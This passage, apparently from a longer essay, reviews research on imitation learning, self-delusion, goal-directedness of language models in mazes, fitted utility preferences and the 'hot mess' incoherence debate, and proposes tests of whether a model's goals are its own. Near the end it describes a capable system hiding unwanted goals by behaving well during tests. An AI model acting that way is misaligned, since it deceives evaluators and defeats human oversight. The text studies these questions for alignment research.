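The loss is the expert's expected total reward minus the imitator's. R is the highest total reward possible, n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner could have adopted, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R, and therefore the limit, grows in proportion to the length of the task if every step can earn up to one point, but neither depends on the length if the whole task earns a single point.

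The result also requires the expert's policy to be among the N candidates. If every step needs its own rule, N grows so quickly with length that the dependence on the square of the length returns. Foster and colleagues prove that, even with one rule for all steps, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with the square of the length if the expert acts differently in the same situation. This is a concern for language models, since people rarely continue a text in only one way.

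In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's loss did not increase with the length of the task once they put the rewards on a common scale. In a simplified test of text generation, length made little difference, though the results were less clear-cut. They still expect that cloning is often unstable in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. The 2010 result is best read as a description of the worst case for cloning.

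### Mistaking one's own choice for the expert's

A different failure can occur even when the imitator predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert which box holds the prize, and he opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box he opened and what he found, but leave out the tip.

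After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert always finds one. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no tip, so it picks either box with probability ½. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. A newcomer to the village would make the same mistake if she planted on a random day and then inferred that the soil must be warm, because people there only plant in warm soil.

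The remedy is to distinguish an action that the model *observes* from one that it *performs*. In the notation of causal inference, performing an action is written with "do":

P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The model's own action is evidence about what will follow, but not about the hidden facts that would have led an expert to take it.

Self-delusion can also make a system ignore failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one that pays out with probability 0.75 and four that pay out with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The table shows the probability it should then give to machine 3 being the best, and the probability it gives if it mistakes its own choice for the expert's.

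| | Correct reasoning | Self-delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After winning nothing | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The deluded imitator ends up more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start, although its only real evidence is a loss. Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Of the three self-deluded imitators, one played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, another mostly played a different wrong machine, and the third found the best one. All three imitators that treated their choices as interventions ended up mainly playing the best machine. These six runs illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it. The table shows why they came out this way.

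More recordings do not solve the problem, because none include the tip. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act and then having the expert show what he would have done. Training then corrects the learner's prediction of the expert without treating the learner's own action as the expert's. They write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." The same problem arises when a language model continues text that includes its own earlier sentences. If one of those sentences is false, the model may continue as though a well-informed person had written it. The effect is larger when the rest of the text gives less indication of what the writer would have known.

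### Following a goal through a maze

For these reasons, an imitator of purposeful people might not act purposefully. Experiments can test whether current models do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers ran the model ten times on each of ten grids.

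In the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% in the largest. The share was 100% on open floors and 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This supports the view that the model was responding to the task and had not just learned a habit of moving in a certain direction.

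When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, picking up the unneeded key resembles the children's useless taps on the puzzle box, except that nobody showed the model this particular step.

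The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. A probe recovered about 70% of the squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so some failures may reflect an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal. Some of these moves must be right on the reconstructed grid by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead nearer to the goal.

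Other probes predicted the model's next moves. The best probe got the next move right 66% of the time using activity from just after the model had finished reasoning, and 42% of the time using activity from before it had reasoned (guessing would give 25%). For the next five moves, probes did better with the activity from before the reasoning, predicting all five correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

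Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find a goal inside a system. Their own probe could not distinguish which of two tasks a network had learned. The maze study by Arghal and colleagues does not refute them, because it probed for a map and a plan, which are easier to define than a goal. Finding information in a model's internal activity also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered that activity, the model's choices changed only if they altered all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. The study covers one fairly small model and one kind of task.

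### Preferences among five hundred outcomes

A model can pursue a goal set by a prompt without having preferences that hold from one prompt to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

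Since answers varied, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and fitted these numbers to the formula

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and σ² is 0.5 for each, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted answers to further comparisons better for more capable models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triads. In more capable models, the utilities of gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of their results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with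 the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

This is better evidence than the made-up utility function of the twitching machine, because these utilities also predicted answers that weren't used to fit them. But a model had to answer "A" or "B" and could not report that it had no preference, so the study can't detect gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The researchers also averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would appear perfectly indifferent. And the answers had no consequences for the model. The open-ended test is closer to action, and there the models often failed to choose what their fitted utilities ranked highest.

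The models' preferences may also be unstable over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 1 to 60 months closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which makes a preference reverse as the earlier reward comes near. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the curve as evidence that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. It also implies that a model acting on those answers month by month would sometimes undo its earlier choices.

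### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked a different question about coherence. When a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They gave models the same task at least 30 times, with different random choices, and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the target, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The study's main measure, which it calls *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by error. For programming tasks, the target was to pass every test of the finished code. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, a single test gives these results:

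| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that were inconsistent. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Combining several attempts or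 allowing more reasoning made the errors more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics dispute both the measure and the inference. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their framing shifts between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". In the table, a program that passes 99% of the time is highly reliable but gets the highest score for incoherence, because its rare failures are not systematic. A commenter on *the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a discussion of the 2023 essay behind the study, makes the related complaint that this notion of coherence favours simple responses to a stimulus. The essay's author had placed a thermostat among the most coherent things.

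*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may still reason for longer because that attempt has gone wrong. Consistent errors also need not come from a goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may have learned a false fact. A system with a goal could also behave inconsistently, by pursuing it through different means on different days. The study is good evidence that long reasoning makes the tested models' failures less predictable, but much weaker evidence about what the models aim at.

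Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat goal persistence, or keeping to an assigned goal over a long task, as one of three dimensions of agency, along with rigid preferences and operating without supervision. They distinguish all three from intelligence. They cite one benchmark that measures how far models drift from their goals over extended interactions, and another, Vending-Bench, in which models fail to behave consistently over long periods. Both benchmarks date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Boddy and Joseph propose reading and adjusting each dimension inside a model, but they had not yet tested the idea.

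### Whose goals are they?

Most of this evidence fits the view that training has given the system goals of its own. It also fits the view that the system reproduces the goal-directed behaviour of the people it learned from, or of whatever character the prompt suggests.

Coherent preferences are not enough to show whether a model has real goals or is only imitating. A model that reproduces one coherent character will have few cycles in its preferences, like the villager who copies only Hanna. The low rate of cycles is evidence against a cruder version of the imitation reading, in which a model draws each answer from a different author. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and suggest the reason is that the models learned from much the same text. This fits both the imitation reading and the view that models acquire real goals from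 what they read, as children may do from their parents.

Behaviour that adapts when its results change could still be imitation. People look for another route when a door is locked, so a good imitation of a person will do so too. To test whether a model has a goal of its own or is imitating a character who has that goal, researchers have to change the character and keep the situation the same. If a model seems to value finishing a maze quickly, for example, they could ask it to continue the stories of an idle wanderer, a collector of keys and a racer, all in the same maze.

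| Observation | Goals of its own | Reproduced goals |
|---|---|---|
| The character changes | The same aim keeps showing through | The aim changes with the character |
| Staying in character would defeat the aim | It departs from the character | It stays in character |
| The key gets a neutral name but the same description | Any wish for the object itself remains | A pull that came from stories about keys disappears |

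The results could be mixed. Reinforcement might fix one aim across all characters while leaving others to vary. A model might also have a single default character whose goals are so stable that we would make the same predictions whether we attributed them to the character or to the system. The second observation in the table therefore matters most, because a goal that governs which character the system plays explains something that the characters alone do not.

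A capable system might also hide its aim. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unwanted goals could behave well whenever that served those goals, including during a test, and so look like a pure imitator. To tell the difference, researchers would need either cases in which the system has no reason to expect a test, or a way to find the aim inside the model, change it, and see whether that one change alters behaviour under every character. The second method still needs much more work, since their own interventions had only weak effects.

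Asking a model trained by imitation does not help determine whether it is a deliberate agent. If it writes that it has thought about its goals and endorses them, the statement could be a report of deliberate agency or an imitation of what a thoughtful person would write in reply.
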